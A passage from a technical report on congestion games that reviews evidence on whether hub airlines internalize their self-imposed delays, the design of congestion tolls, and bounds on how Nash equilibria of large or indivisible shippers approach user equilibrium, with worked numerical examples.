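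Alternatively, the hub airline may move first and foresee the response. It then gains nothing by scheduling fewer flights, so it schedules as if it ignored the delay it causes itself. *Atomistic Congestion Tolls at Concentrated Airports?* also covers intermediate cases. A single rival that takes into account the delay it causes itself replaces between half and all of the flights the hub cancels. If passengers do not regard the two airlines' flights as interchangeable, the hub takes into account part of the delay it causes itself, even when there is a fringe.

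In the basic fringe model, the small airlines determine the length of the queue whenever they fly at the peak, whether or not the hub airline limits its own peak flights. Network B behaves the same way up to s = 1/2. A long queue therefore does not prove that a hub airline ignores the delay it causes its own flights, which complicates most of the evidence.

#### Comparing airports

The studies that found lower delays at airports with a dominant carrier compare airports with different degrees of concentration. Brueckner (2002) used a small data set, and Mayer and Sinai's *Network Effects, Congestion Externalities, and Air Traffic Delays* (2003) used a much larger one.

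In terms of the model, the finding suggests that few small airlines at these airports are ready to add flights at the peak. If many were, concentration would make no difference, as on the flat part of network B. Another possible explanation is that airlines choose hubs at airports with room to grow, in which case delays would be low without any restraint on their part.

Mayer and Sinai also found that hubbing influences delay more than concentration does. A hub airline bunches its flights into short periods so that passengers can change planes without a long wait. Most of the extra travel time falls on the hub airline itself, and very little falls on other airlines' flights at the same airports. A hub airline can therefore take all of its own delay into account and still choose a long queue, because the connections are worth it. Small airlines also seem to mostly avoid the busiest periods,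 which makes the hub more like a shipper with a very large s than one surrounded by small traffic. Small airlines might still move in if the peaks became less crowded.

#### Comparing hours of the day

Daniel (1995), in *Congestion Pricing and Capacity of Large Hub Airports*, studied the shape of the peak at Minneapolis-St. Paul airport. He modelled the runway as a random queue, with airlines trading time in the queue against the cost of flying earlier or later than preferred. He estimated the relative size of these costs from the airport's traffic and simulated the equilibrium under several assumptions about the dominant airline, Northwest. In one version, Northwest ignored the delay its flights caused one another. In another, it took that delay into account and treated the other airlines' schedules as given. In a third it moved first, and in a fourth the airlines colluded.

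The actual peaks were too sharp for an airline that took into account the delays it caused its own flights. The version of the model in which every airline ignored the delays it caused fitted better. Daniel attributed this to the fringe of smaller airlines.

Daniel and Harback (2008), in *(When) Do hub airlines internalize their self-imposed congestion delays?*, extended the test to 27 major US airports. They calculated delays for every minute of peak travel days and separated each aircraft's own delay from the delays it imposed on its airline's other aircraft and on other airlines. At most of the airports, the tests rejected the hypothesis that airlines internalize the delays they impose on themselves.

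These tests bear more directly on the large shipper's condition than a comparison of average delays, since they use the timing of flights. But their conclusions depend on what they assume about when airlines would like to fly. Molnar objects that in Daniel's framework all departures within a time window have the same ideal time, whatever their destination or airline. A hub that schedules departures into the middle of a peak then appears to do so for strategic reasons, when it may just be letting passengers connect. This objection is serious because Mayer and Sinai trace much of the delay to hubbing. Daniel's results reject the combination of self-restraint and a shared ideal time, so self-restraint could still hold if ideal times differ.

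#### How one airline picks its hours

Molnar tries to separate the two motives. The study treats each flight's departure time as a choice among alternatives and estimates how much the airline gains from possible connections and from departing when passengers prefer to fly. An engineering model of the runway gives the extra delay that one more flight would cause at each hour.

This delay depends on other flights' schedules, which respond to the same demand, so a simple correlation would be misleading. Molnar therefore uses weather. At some airports and in some seasons, bad weather tends to cut runway capacity at particular hours, so an extra flight then adds more delay. If the weather affects schedules only through congestion, an airline that dislikes delay should avoid those hours. Molnar also uses conditions at the other end of each route, since a flight's departure time has to suit both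 airports.

Airlines avoided hours of high marginal delay at their spoke airports. At their hubs, they added flights at those hours, especially at times more valuable to competitors. Molnar's interpretation is that the hub airline uses the queue to keep rivals out, and that entrants would take the benefit of a shorter queue anyway.

This finding is hard to reconcile with any version of the routing model, because the model's shippers and commuters are all indifferent to other people's delay. An airline that competes for passengers may gain when its rivals are late, and neither the Nash condition nor the mixed equilibrium has a term for that gain. Freight companies that only pay for transport have less reason to want their rivals delayed, so the finding is a warning about applying the model where the players sell to the same customers. The finding holds only if the weather does not otherwise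 influence which hours a hub prefers.

#### O'Hare, 2002 to 2006

The most direct evidence that small airlines fill the gap when large ones cut flights comes from Chicago. The US government lifted its limits on flights at O'Hare in June 2002. Traffic and delays grew from 2004, and the Federal Aviation Administration persuaded United and American, the two big airlines there, to cut flights voluntarily. According to Molnar, new entrants undermined the cuts, and the agency brought back the limits in August 2006. Resources for the Future's *Using the Price System to Reduce Airport Congestion* cites the episode as the gap-filling that the fringe model predicts.

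The episode involves only one airport, and earlier limits had kept airlines out of it for years, so some of the newcomers might have arrived without the cuts. Still, unlike the other evidence, it shows what happened after large players actually withdrew flights. It is evidence about how the fringe responds, however, and cannot show whether United and American would have held back voluntarily.

#### What toll to charge

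If a hub airline operates nearly all the flights and takes into account the delay its flights cause one another, its optimal toll is close to zero. But *Atomistic Congestion Tolls at Concentrated Airports?* finds that if fringe airlines add flights to replace those the hub cuts, the hub and the fringe should both pay the full toll that would apply to individual commuters.

In Network A with one large shipper, the optimum puts 0.5 on road 1, and the commuters' toll there is 1/2. Suppose that everybody pays this toll and the large shipper has s = 0.4. Small shippers then use road 1 until its flow is 0.5, the large shipper stays off it, and the total cost falls from 0.84 to the optimal 0.75. Although the large shipper already takes its own delay into account, charging it the full toll does no harm, because small traffic replaces whatever it withdraws from road 1.

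When s is 0.8, small shippers have only 0.2 of the traffic, and all of it is already on road 1. The large shipper pays the toll on top of its self-imposed cost, so it cuts its flow there to 0.15. Road 1 then carries 0.35, and the total cost is 0.773, compared with 0.76 without a toll. On this network, the commuters' toll raises the total cost once the large shipper has more than three quarters of the traffic.

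Continental's 79 per cent share at Newark is just over that threshold. But network A has a fixed amount of traffic from small shippers, while an airport may have airlines waiting to enter, as O'Hare did. The more of these airlines there are, the safer the full toll becomes.

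## Shippers with different constraints and the size of the error

Nash flows approach the user equilibrium when no shipper stays large. However, Haurie and Marcotte's theorem does not give the size of the gap at a given N, and its sequence contains only exact copies of a few original shippers. Real users differ more in their constraints. For example, some lorries are too heavy for a bridge, and some households cannot move their heating to the night.

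In *Routing Game on Parallel Networks*, Jacquot and Wan let each user have its own constraints and preferences, and they bound the gap between the two equilibria using constants that a planner can know before computing either one.

### Cutting a continuum into groups

The network consists of parallel links. A link can be a road, a communication channel or an hour of the day, in which case "routing" means deciding when to use electricity. The users form a continuum, labelled by a number θ between 0 and 1, and user θ chooses its flows x from a feasible set of its own. The set might fix the user's total load and cap its flow on each link. For electricity it might also limit how fast consumption changes from one hour to the next. The user's cost is

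Σ x t(X) − u(x), summed over the links,

where u measures how much the user likes the pattern x. A typical choice of u is minus a weight times the squared distance between x and the pattern the user would prefer if links were free.

The users are divided into N groups, each controlled by one shipper. The shipper routes its group's entire load and takes into account the delay this traffic causes itself, which a single user would not do. Its feasible set is roughly that of a typical member, scaled by the group's size.

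For the Nash equilibrium of these shippers to approach the user equilibrium, the share m of users in the largest group must go to zero. The mismatch d between a group's feasible set, scaled down to one user, and its members' own feasible sets must also go to zero. Jacquot and Wan measure d by the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of one set lies from the nearest point of the other. Suppose two users each have a load of 1, and one may send at most 0.4 over road 1 while the other may send at most 0.6. If their shipper uses a cap of 0.5 per user, the nearest permitted pattern can be off by 0.1 on each road, so d is 0.14.

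There are two ways to divide the users into groups. If limits and preferences vary continuously with θ, apart from a few jumps, one can cut the interval from 0 to 1 into equal slices, add a cut at each jump, and let the user in the middle of each slice represent it. If p numbers describe each user, one can instead divide the range of each number into ν parts and group the users who fall into the same cell. This makes up to ν^p groups, or up to 10,000 with four numbers and ten parts. If many users are identical, they all fall into one cell, and one has to divide that cell further to keep m small.

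### The bound on total flows

Suppose first that users have no preferences and care only about cost. Let X be the total link flows at a Nash equilibrium of the N shippers and X* those at the user equilibrium. Then

(distance between X and X*)² ≤ (2/c₀)(B d + C(M + 1)² m).

The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences over the links. The constants c₀ and C are the smallest and largest slopes of the link costs, M is the size of the largest flow pattern any user can choose, and B is the largest possible size of the vector of link costs. In the earlier proofs, M was the steepest slope. The link costs must be convex, and c₀ must be positive.

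The proof again combines the variational inequalities of the two equilibria. Jacquot and Wan use a feasible flow near X as the alternative in the inequality for user equilibrium, and a feasible flow near X* in the one for Nash equilibrium, because X itself may break some users' limits and X* may break some shippers'. Each replacement shifts the total flow by at most d and its cost by at most B d, so the two together add at most 2B d.

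The self-imposed costs add the other term. A shipper with a share mᵢ of the users has a flow of at most mᵢ(M + 1), where the extra 1 leaves room for mismatch. Its self-imposed cost is therefore at most C mᵢ(M + 1), and rerouting can change its flow by at most 2mᵢ(M + 1). The product is 2C(M + 1)²mᵢ². Since the shares add up to 1, their squares add up to at most m, and the sum over shippers is at most 2C(M + 1)²m. Adding the two inequalities gives

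Σ (t(X) − t(X*))(X − X*) ≤ 2B d + 2C(M + 1)² m.

Every link cost rises at a rate of at least c₀, so the left side is at least c₀ times the squared distance.

If there are several Nash equilibria, the bound holds for each of them. In 2018 Jacquot and Wan knew of no proof that the equilibrium on parallel links is unique when users have arbitrary convex feasible sets, and of no counterexample.

### How loose the bound is

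If all users are alike, d is zero and m is 1/N, so the bound on the distance falls as 1/√N. On network B, where the two roads have cost functions x₁ and x₂ + 1/2, the exact error on each road is 1/(4(N + 1)). With c₀ = C = M = 1 for this network, the bound on the squared distance is 8/N.

| Shippers N | Exact distance | Two-road bound | Jacquot and Wan's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.071 | 0.89 |
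| 100 | 0.0035 | 0.0071 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.00035 | 0.00071 | 0.089 |

No two ways of dividing the traffic are more than 1.41 apart, so the bound is almost uninformative with ten shippers. The bound alone guarantees that the flow on road 1 is within 0.01 of the user equilibrium only with at least 40,000 shippers, although 24 are actually enough.

Most of the slack comes from one step of the proof, which allows for a shipper that reroutes its entire load. If X is already close to X*, the shippers between them need to move only the difference. On two roads this can be made precise. Suppose X* has g more on road 1 than X does. Some shippers then have room to add traffic to road 1, and together they can add exactly g. The Nash condition implies that the cost difference holding them back is at most the self-imposed cost of a single shipper, which is C times the largest load ℓ or less. The cost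 difference between the roads changes at a rate of at least s₁ + s₂, the sum of their smallest slopes, so

g ≤ C ℓ/(s₁ + s₂).

This gives the third column of the table, whose values are about twice the exact distance. It also covers network A, where one road has a slope of zero and Jacquot and Wan's bound does not apply. The shippers may have different loads and caps, as long as their caps allow the same range of total flows as the caps of the users they represent. On two roads, the true error therefore shrinks in proportion to the largest load.

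The mismatch term can also overstate the error. In the example with caps of 0.4 and 0.6, the two users can together send 1 unit over road 1, the same as two users with caps of 0.5. The total is unaffected, but the bound still includes a term for d = 0.14. With the grid recipe, the mismatch falls only as 1/ν while the number of groups grows as ν^p. Halving the guaranteed distance requires a quarter of the mismatch, so for p = 4 it takes 256 times as many groups.

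The looser bound is more general, since it holds for any number of parallel links, any convex constraints and any mixture of group sizes. It also makes the user equilibrium of a varied population computable. With infinitely many different users, the variational inequality has infinitely many unknowns, while the Nash equilibrium of N shippers has finitely many, and the bound gives a number of groups guaranteed to be enough for a given accuracy.

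### When individual flows converge too

The bound applies to total flows, and without preferences it cannot be extended to individual flows. At the user equilibrium of network B both roads cost 0.75, so users are indifferent between them. A quarter of the users may send everything over road 2, or every user may send a quarter of its load there. At the Nash equilibrium, equal shippers all split their loads in the same ratio, close to three to one, but the user equilibrium has no unique pattern of individual flows to which theirs could converge.

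Preferences can settle the matter. Jacquot and Wan's second theorem assumes that each u is strongly concave, which means that it curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with some fixed curvature α > 0, the same for all users. A user then has one best pattern at given link costs, and users with similar limits and tastes choose similar patterns. Give each user its equal part of its group's flow and compare that with what the user does at the user equilibrium. The squared distance, averaged over all users, is at most

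(2/α)[(B + Γ) d + C(M + 1)² m + M e].

Here Γ is the largest marginal preference (the rate at which u changes with the user's flows), and e is the largest difference in marginal preference between a group and its members. The bound grows without limit as α approaches zero, as expected, because nearly indifferent users could choose almost any flows. Because the bound is an average, a small fraction of users may still be far from their group's pattern.

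Jacquot and Wan test this on an electricity example. User θ needs sin(πθ) units if θ is below 0.7 and 0.3 units otherwise, and divides them between an off-peak period that costs X and a peak period that costs 1 + 2X. Every user would like to consume at the peak, and deviating from that ideal costs θ times the squared distance from it. Jacquot and Wan divide the population equally among 5, 20, 40 and then 100 shippers. In each case, the shippers re-optimise in turn until every shipper's optimality conditions hold to within 0.001. As the number of shippers grows, their peak consumption as a function of θ approaches that of the individual users. The limit jumps only at θ = 0.7, where demand also jumps.

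In the user equilibrium of this example, a user who consumes in both periods moves 0.237/θ units off-peak, and a user whose total demand is smaller than that moves all of it off-peak. About 0.415 of the 0.595 units demanded end up off-peak. A user's peak consumption drops from 0.47 units to zero as θ rises past 0.7.

With 20 shippers, the off-peak total is 0.416, an error of about 0.001. Individual patterns are less accurate. The shipper for users around θ = 0.325 moves 0.71 units per user off-peak, while the users themselves would move 0.73. Other shippers err in the opposite direction, so most of these errors cancel in the total.

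Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover the example, because the weight θ falls to zero at one end of the population and no single α works for everyone. This does not matter here. At the equilibrium prices, the users who care least, those with θ below about 0.3, strictly prefer to move all their consumption off-peak, so the prices alone determine their behaviour.

### Infinitely many types and shared limits

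The parallel-link model is a special case of an aggregative game, in which a player's cost depends on its own action and on the total of all players' actions. *Nonsmooth Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints and Infinitely Many Classes of Players* (Jacquot and Wan, 2018) extends both theorems to such games. The extension allows costs with kinks, as under a tariff whose rate steps up above a threshold, and limits on the total, such as the capacity of a power grid.

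A shared limit makes equilibrium harder to define. A negligible user cannot push the total over the limit or bring it back under, so "the best choice that respects the limit" has no meaning for one user alone. Jacquot and Wan require that no collective change within the limit lowers total cost at current marginal costs. The bound then gains a factor that grows as there is less slack under the limit. The self-imposed cost appears in a general form, as the largest change in a shipper's marginal cost when it accounts for its own effect on the total.

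The proof needs strong monotonicity, which roughly means that marginal costs must rise at some minimum rate as the flows change. Strictly increasing link costs were enough when a finite number of shippers split into copies, because every bounded sequence of flows then had a convergent subsequence. With infinitely many types, the individual flows need not have one. For example, neighbouring users could alternate between two roads in an ever finer pattern, so that every group's average flow converges but no user's own flow does.

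The main theorem of *Nonatomic Aggregative Games with Infinitely Many Types* (Jacquot and Wan, 2019) uses the grouping only to reduce the number of types and keeps everyone a price-taker. An appendix sketches the Nash version. In the paper's illustration, 30 million French households divide their energy use between peak and off-peak hours. Their demands are spread evenly between 0 and 20 kWh, and each period's price is proportional to its average use. The energy operator knows the distribution of demands but not the individual households, so it sorts them into I classes. If every class takes the demand of its largest household, the computed total flows are too high by a fraction of exactly 1/I. If the peak price rises twice as fast as the off-peak price, 100 classes produce an error of 0.7 per cent of the total energy, while the theorem guarantees only that it is at most 28 per cent. Using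 the middle household of each class removes the error.

The error here comes entirely from mismatch in how firms split their loads between the two periods. If a single firm ran each class, the totals would be the same, because when prices are proportional to use, a firm that splits its load in the same ratio as everyone else also imposes equal costs on itself in the two periods.

### Nash and price-taking behaviour in the same game

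With 50 delivery firms, the natural benchmark may be the same 50 firms each ignoring its own effect on congestion, rather than a continuum. In *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017), Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues compare this Wardrop equilibrium with the Nash equilibrium of the same N-player game, where costs depend on a player's own strategy and on the average strategy. The comparison involves no limiting population that the N players could fail to match, and the players who join as N grows may be quite unlike those already there. The only earlier bound they knew of on the distance between the two equilibria assumed identical replicas of the players.

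Let R be the size of the largest strategy, and let L be the fastest rate at which a player's cost can change with the average strategy. Price-taking behaviour is again an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than 2RL/N by deviating. On network B, with strategies measured per unit of load, this bound is 2/N, which is 64 times the true gain, though both fall in proportion to 1/N.

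To bound the distance between the equilibria, Paccagnan and colleagues assume that the marginal costs in one of the two problems are strongly monotone with constant α. The full lists of N strategies are then at most L/(α√N) apart. This distance combines the differences of all the players, so the averages differ by at most L/(αN). If players have strongly concave preferences, α does not shrink with N, and the bound on the error in the average falls as 1/N, the same rate as in the exact formulas for the two-road networks.

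This argument fails without preferences. On network B the constant for the Nash conditions is only 1/N, and the bound on the full lists grows with the number of shippers. Paccagnan and colleagues therefore have a separate result for pure congestion costs. It uses only the strong monotonicity of the link costs and bounds the difference in averages by √(2RL/(αN)). On network B with a hundred shippers, this bound is 0.14, which is half of Jacquot and Wan's figure but still 40 times the exact distance.

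These bounds are also useful for computation, because the algorithms that Paccagnan and colleagues propose need monotone marginal costs, and often only one of the two problems has them. One can then compute that problem's equilibrium and use the bound to determine how far away the other can be. But the two equilibria can be close in every game without converging as the number of shippers grows, since both can keep shifting if new shippers keep changing the mix of loads and limits.

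## Loads that cannot be split and loads that may not travel

The shippers considered so far could divide their loads among routes as finely as they liked, but a private car, a ship or an aircraft has to take one route. Rosenthal (1973), in *The network equilibrium problem in integers*, modelled such traffic as a game in which each traveller picks a single path. Planners were already using continuous flows to approximate indivisible traffic. Rosenthal asked "in what sense is it a good approximation?" and gave an example in which the approximation is bad.

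### Six travellers and a shared link

Six travellers start at the same point and go to six different destinations. Each has their own direct road, which costs 40 times the square of its flow, and a second route over a shared link, which costs 7 plus its flow. In the continuous solution, every traveller sends half a unit on each route. Each direct road then costs 40 × ¼ = 10, and the shared link carries 3 units and costs 7 + 3 = 10.

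Real travellers cannot split themselves between routes. The travel cost is 40 for anyone who takes a direct road and at most 13 on the shared link, so all six use the shared link at the only equilibrium. The link then carries twice the traffic that the continuous solution predicts, and each traveller's cost is 13 instead of 10.

This error is separate from the one caused by self-imposed costs. If the six were shippers who could split their loads, each would send a share x by the direct road until its marginal cost there, 120x², equalled its marginal cost on the shared link, 7 + X + (1 − x). The total flow on the shared link, X, would then be 4.12.

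Now replace each traveller with m smaller ones, each carrying a load of 1/m to the original's destination. If k of the m loads for a destination go direct, the direct road costs 10(2k/m)².

When m is even, half of them can go direct. Both routes cost 10, and a load that switched would pay more, so the shared link carries 3, as in the continuous solution. When m is odd, an exact half is impossible, and (m − 1)/2 loads per destination go direct. The shared link then carries

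X = 6 − 6(m − 1)/(2m) = 3(1 + 1/m)

and costs 10 + 3/m. A load that left it for a direct road would pay 10(1 + 1/m)², which is more than 10 + 20/m, so it stays. The loads on the direct roads pay less than 10 and stay too.

No other flow is possible for odd m. If the shared link carried more, some destination would have at most (m − 3)/2 loads on its direct road, and another could join them for less than 10. If it carried less, some direct road would have at least (m + 1)/2 loads, each costing more than 10 + 20/m, and any of them could switch to the shared link for less than 10 + 4/m. By the same reasoning, 3 is the only possible flow for even m.

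| Loads per original traveller m | Flow on shared link | Cost of shared link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 13 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 10.6 |
| 25 | 3.12 | 10.12 |
| 26 | 3 | 10 |
| User equilibrium | 3 | 10 |

The flow converges to the user equilibrium, but not steadily, since going from two loads per traveller to three makes the approximation worse. For odd m, each of the six destinations has half a load too few on its direct road. All six errors have the same sign, so they add up to 6/(2m) = 3/m on the shared link.

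Rosenthal also objected that the cost of a fraction of a traveller is hard to interpret. Suppose one traveller can use either of two roads, each of which costs √x at flow x. The continuous solution puts half a unit on each road at a cost of 0.71, but the traveller incurs a cost of 1 on either road.

### Rosenthal's sum and the dispatcher

Rosenthal also proved that an equilibrium always exists when each traveller has one unit of traffic. For a link with n travellers, take the sum t(1) + t(2) + … + t(n), and add these sums over all links. When one traveller changes route, the total loses t(n) for every link they leave and gains t(n + 1) for every link they join, so it changes by exactly as much as that traveller's own cost. Some routing minimises the total because there are finitely many routings, and nobody can gain by switching from it.

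Rosenthal's sum is Beckmann's integral with the smooth curve replaced by steps. As the steps shrink, the sum approaches the integral. But not every equilibrium minimises the sum. One of Rosenthal's examples has two travellers and two equilibria, and only one of the equilibria minimises it.

The proof fails if one player controls several indivisible vehicles and cares about their combined cost. Rosenthal's example has a driver with one vehicle and a dispatcher with two. Road 1 costs each vehicle 3 plus twice the number of vehicles on it. Road 2 costs nothing for a single vehicle, 6 each for two and 7 each for three. The dispatcher's vehicles that take road 1 must then cross another link, which costs each vehicle 4 times the number of vehicles on it. Each cell of the table gives the driver's cost and then the dispatcher's total.

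| | Dispatcher: both on road 1 | Dispatcher: one on each | Dispatcher: both on road 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver on road 1 | 9, 34 | 7, 11 | 5, 12 |
| Driver on road 2 | 0, 30 | 6, 15 | 7, 14 |

If the dispatcher splits the vehicles, the driver prefers road 2, which costs 6 instead of 7. The dispatcher then moves both vehicles to road 2, which lowers its total cost from 15 to 14. This makes the driver return to road 1, and the dispatcher splits the vehicles again, which lowers its cost from 12 to 11. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where the driver chooses each road with probability 1/2 and the dispatcher splits the vehicles with probability 2/3.

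When loads are unequal, there may be no equilibrium in which every player uses a fixed route, even if each player has only one load, although straight-line link costs rule this out. Nash's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium in which players choose their routes at random. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium, but this report calls it a random equilibrium because it already uses "mixed" for networks shared by large and negligible shippers. Link flows at a random equilibrium are also random, so a convergence theorem has to describe what happens to their whole distribution.

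### When every load becomes small

Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020) proved such a theorem for general networks in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*. It requires the same conditions given earlier for divisible shippers of unequal size, chiefly that the largest load tends to zero.

For any choice of equilibrium in each game of the sequence, pure or mixed, the expected flows stay bounded, and the limit of every convergent subsequence is a user equilibrium. Along such a subsequence, the probability that the actual flows differ from the limit by more than any fixed positive amount goes to zero. As with divisible loads, the whole sequence converges if link costs are strictly increasing.

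Cominetti and colleagues knew of no earlier convergence theorem for unequal indivisible loads. The closest was Milchtaich's 2000 result for equal loads that each choose a single resource. Sandholm's 2001 work concerned the convergence of functions like Rosenthal's sum.

The proof first shows that the randomness disappears. If a load of size w uses a link with probability σ, its contribution to the flow has variance w²σ(1 − σ), which is at most w²/4. The loads choose independently, so the variance of the link flow is at most

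¼ Σ w² ≤ ¼ × (largest load) × (total traffic),

which tends to zero. The sum of squared loads also bounded the error for divisible shippers.

Each load affects its own cost, because the flow on a link it uses certainly includes it, whereas the overall flow includes it only with some probability. The two flows differ by at most the size of the load, which also tends to zero. Since link costs are continuous, the expected cost of a link to any load that uses it approaches t(X*), where X* is the limit of the expected flows.

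Finally, suppose a route carries traffic in the limit. In every game far enough along the sequence, some load takes this route with positive probability, and its expected cost there is no higher than on any alternative. Taking the limit on both sides gives the same inequality at the costs t(X*), which is the definition of user equilibrium.

The proof does not use derivatives of link costs, so it only requires costs to be continuous and never fall with flow. The earlier proof needed a bound on t′ because shippers who can split their loads compare marginal costs, but a shipper with an indivisible load only compares the cost of one route with that of another.

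If slopes are bounded, the argument also extends to dispatchers with several vehicles, as long as each dispatcher's whole fleet becomes a vanishing share of the traffic. The extra delay that moving one vehicle causes the rest of the fleet is then too small to influence the dispatcher's choice.

The paper gives two examples of how the theorem applies when there are multiple equilibria. In the simpler one, n loads of size 1/n choose between two identical roads. They may split evenly, each may toss a coin, or some may commit to one road and some to the other while the rest randomise. If every load tosses a coin, the flow on each road has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 for a hundred loads and 0.005 for ten thousand. All these equilibria approach the even split as n grows.

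The other example is the Wheatstone network. Two routes join the origin to the destination. Each has one link whose cost equals its flow and one link whose cost is always 1, in opposite orders. A zero-cost shortcut connects the midpoints of the routes, so a load can use both links whose cost equals their flow and avoid the other two. At user equilibrium, all traffic takes the shortcut at a cost of 2, although an even split between the two original routes would lower the cost to 1.5.

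With two loads of size ½, one equilibrium has both on the shortcut, and another has one on each original route at a cost of 1.5. With three or more loads, the better equilibrium no longer exists. At least n − 1 loads take the shortcut, and the last is indifferent among all three routes, so it may randomize over them with any probabilities. The effect of its choice shrinks as n grows.

### The size of the error

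Cominetti and colleagues also bound the error when the slopes of all link costs lie between c₀ > 0 and C. For straight-line costs, the root-mean-square distance between the flow on a link and its value at user equilibrium is at most

√w × [½√D + √(2rCD/c₀)],

where w is the largest load, D is the total traffic and r is the largest number of links on any route. Curved costs add another term under the second root. The part with ½√D covers the randomness of the flow, and the rest covers the distance between the average flow and the user equilibrium.

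On two identical roads with t(X) = X and a hundred loads of 0.01, the bound is 0.19. If each load picks its road by a coin toss, the true error is 0.05. This is exactly the part of the bound that covers randomness, and the average flow has no error. Halving the error in this equilibrium takes four times as many loads. The error is much smaller when loads settle on fixed roads, since they can then split evenly to within half a load.

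The bound grows without limit as c₀ approaches zero, and another of the paper's examples shows that the error can too. Two origin-destination pairs each have a private road whose cost is β times its flow. Each pair also has a second route, which takes an access road with the same cost function to a shared link whose cost is its total flow. If β is small, a tiny change in cost is enough to cause a large change in flow.

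With β = 0.01, loads of 0.01, and demands of 26.5 and 27.03, pair 1 sends nothing over the shared link at user equilibrium and pair 2 sends 0.265. But the loads also have a Nash equilibrium in which pair 1 sends 0.25 and pair 2 sends 0.01. Pair 1's loads have a cost of 0.2625 on either route. Each pair 2 load on the private road has a cost of 0.2702 and would have the same cost after switching, because its own 0.01 would raise the cost of the shared link.

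The flow on the shared link is nearly right, at 0.26 instead of 0.265, but it belongs to the wrong pair. In general, the error in each pair's flow is about w/(4β), so it still goes to zero as the loads shrink on a fixed network. The theoretical bound for this case is about 15, while the true error is roughly 0.25, and Cominetti and colleagues know of no case in which the bound is exact.

### Full-size loads that are seldom on the road

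In the theorem above, each player's load gets smaller as the number of players grows. In a growing city, each car is still one unit of traffic, but the chance that it is on a given road in a given few minutes may become small. The second half of the paper therefore keeps every load at one unit and assumes that each traveller is present with a small probability, independently of the others. Travellers choose routes in advance, without knowing who else will travel.

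Suppose the expected number of travellers is 5. The travel cost on link 1 is k² per user when k travellers are on it, and the cost on link 2 is always 10. If the 5 units consisted of many tiny loads, all certain to travel, the flow X on link 1 would settle where X² = 10, at about 3.16.

Now suppose there are n travellers, each present with probability 5/n. A traveller who is present and takes link 1 pays (1 + B)², where B is the number of others on the link. For each n, the table gives the number of travellers who plan to use link 1 in an equilibrium where nobody chooses at random.

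| Travellers n | Chance each is present | Number who plan to use link 1 | Expected flow on link 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4 or 5 | 2 or 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 38 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 372 | 1.86 |
| Limit | – | – | 1.85 |

The limit comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events when a great many are possible, each is unlikely and they are independent. Its variance equals its mean. If the number of others on link 1 is Poisson with mean x, the expected cost to a user is

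E[(1 + Poisson(x))²] = (1 + x)² + x = 1 + 3x + x².

Setting this equal to 10 gives x = 1.85.

The answer is below 3.16 for two reasons. First, each traveller counts their own car, which no longer becomes negligible. This alone would give (1 + x)² = 10 and x = 2.16. Second, the number of other cars varies, and because the cost curve bends upwards, days with more cars than average raise the average cost more than days with fewer cars lower it. This accounts for the rest of the reduction.

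A planner who expected 3.16 travellers on link 1 would also misjudge costs, because with that average each user's expected cost would be 20.5, more than twice the cost of link 2. Even at the true equilibrium, a user of link 1 meets at least three others 28 per cent of the time and then faces a cost of 16 or more.

The general theorem has the same form as the one for shrinking loads. The number of travellers grows without limit, the largest probability of being present tends to zero, and the expected demand of each pair converges. Every limit of the expected flows is then a user equilibrium, but for the altered link costs

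t̃(x) = E[t(1 + Poisson(x))].

The actual number of travellers on each link tends to a Poisson variable with that mean. The numbers on different routes become independent, but the numbers on two links need not, because one route may use both.

The proof uses a classical estimate. If each traveller is present with probability at most u, the number of travellers on a link is nearly Poisson with the same mean, and the probability of any event differs by at most u between the two distributions. A traveller who is present therefore faces an expected cost close to t̃(x), and the last step of the earlier proof applies with t̃ in place of t.

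The estimate requires link costs that don't grow too fast. Polynomials and exponentials are allowed, but k! is not. The queueing delay 1/(C − X) is also excluded because a Poisson number of vehicles exceeds any capacity C with positive probability.

Uncertain presence also guarantees an equilibrium without random choices, even if the travellers have different probabilities of being present, because the expected value of Rosenthal's sum still changes in proportion to a traveller's change in expected cost when that traveller switches. It also makes t̃ strictly increasing whenever t never falls and is not constant. For example, if a road has zero cost for up to ten cars and a positive cost beyond that, t has a flat stretch but t̃ does not, because there is always some chance of an eleventh car. The expected flows on such links therefore have only one possible limit.

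### The same network with opposite predictions

The difference between the two limits is largest where only a few vehicles are on a link at a time, as the Wheatstone network shows. Suppose that n travellers with full-size loads are each present with probability 1/n, so that expected demand is 1, as before. The shortcut route uses both of the links whose cost equals their flow, and a traveller adds a full unit to each, so the shortcut costs at least 2 even on an otherwise empty network. Whatever routes the others choose, one of the two original routes has a lower expected cost than the shortcut.

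In the limit, the altered cost of these links is 1 + x. Half the travellers take each original route, at a cost of 2.5, while the shortcut would cost 3. If the tiny loads are certain to travel, almost all the traffic takes the shortcut.

On busy links the two predictions nearly agree. In the example with a link that costs k², if the expected demand is 500 and the alternative costs 100,000, the ordinary user equilibrium puts 316.2 vehicles on the link and the altered one puts 314.7. The difference stays close to 1.5 vehicles however large the flow becomes, so it matters for a country lane or a small server but hardly at all for a motorway. Day-to-day variation shrinks more slowly relative to the flow. A Poisson variable with a mean of 315 still has a standard deviation of about 18, or 6 per cent of the mean.

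Cominetti and colleagues compare the Poisson prediction with traffic counts from a road in Dublin, taken in ten-minute intervals on Thursday mornings in 2017 and 2018. Between 7:00 and 7:10 the counts range from roughly 90 to 165 vehicles. In each interval, a Poisson curve with the same mean as the counts follows the histogram quite closely. *Large Congestion Games* (Cominetti, 2020) shows the same data up to 8:00, when the counts were higher.

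These histograms are evidence that drivers turn up independently, but not that they choose routes as the equilibrium requires, because the paper proves that flows become Poisson for any choice of routes, as long as each traveller is unlikely to be present. The comparison is also an illustration from a single road, and Cominetti and colleagues expect the Poisson shape only at moderate congestion. It does show that a single predicted flow, which is all that user equilibrium provides, leaves out a good deal of ordinary variation.

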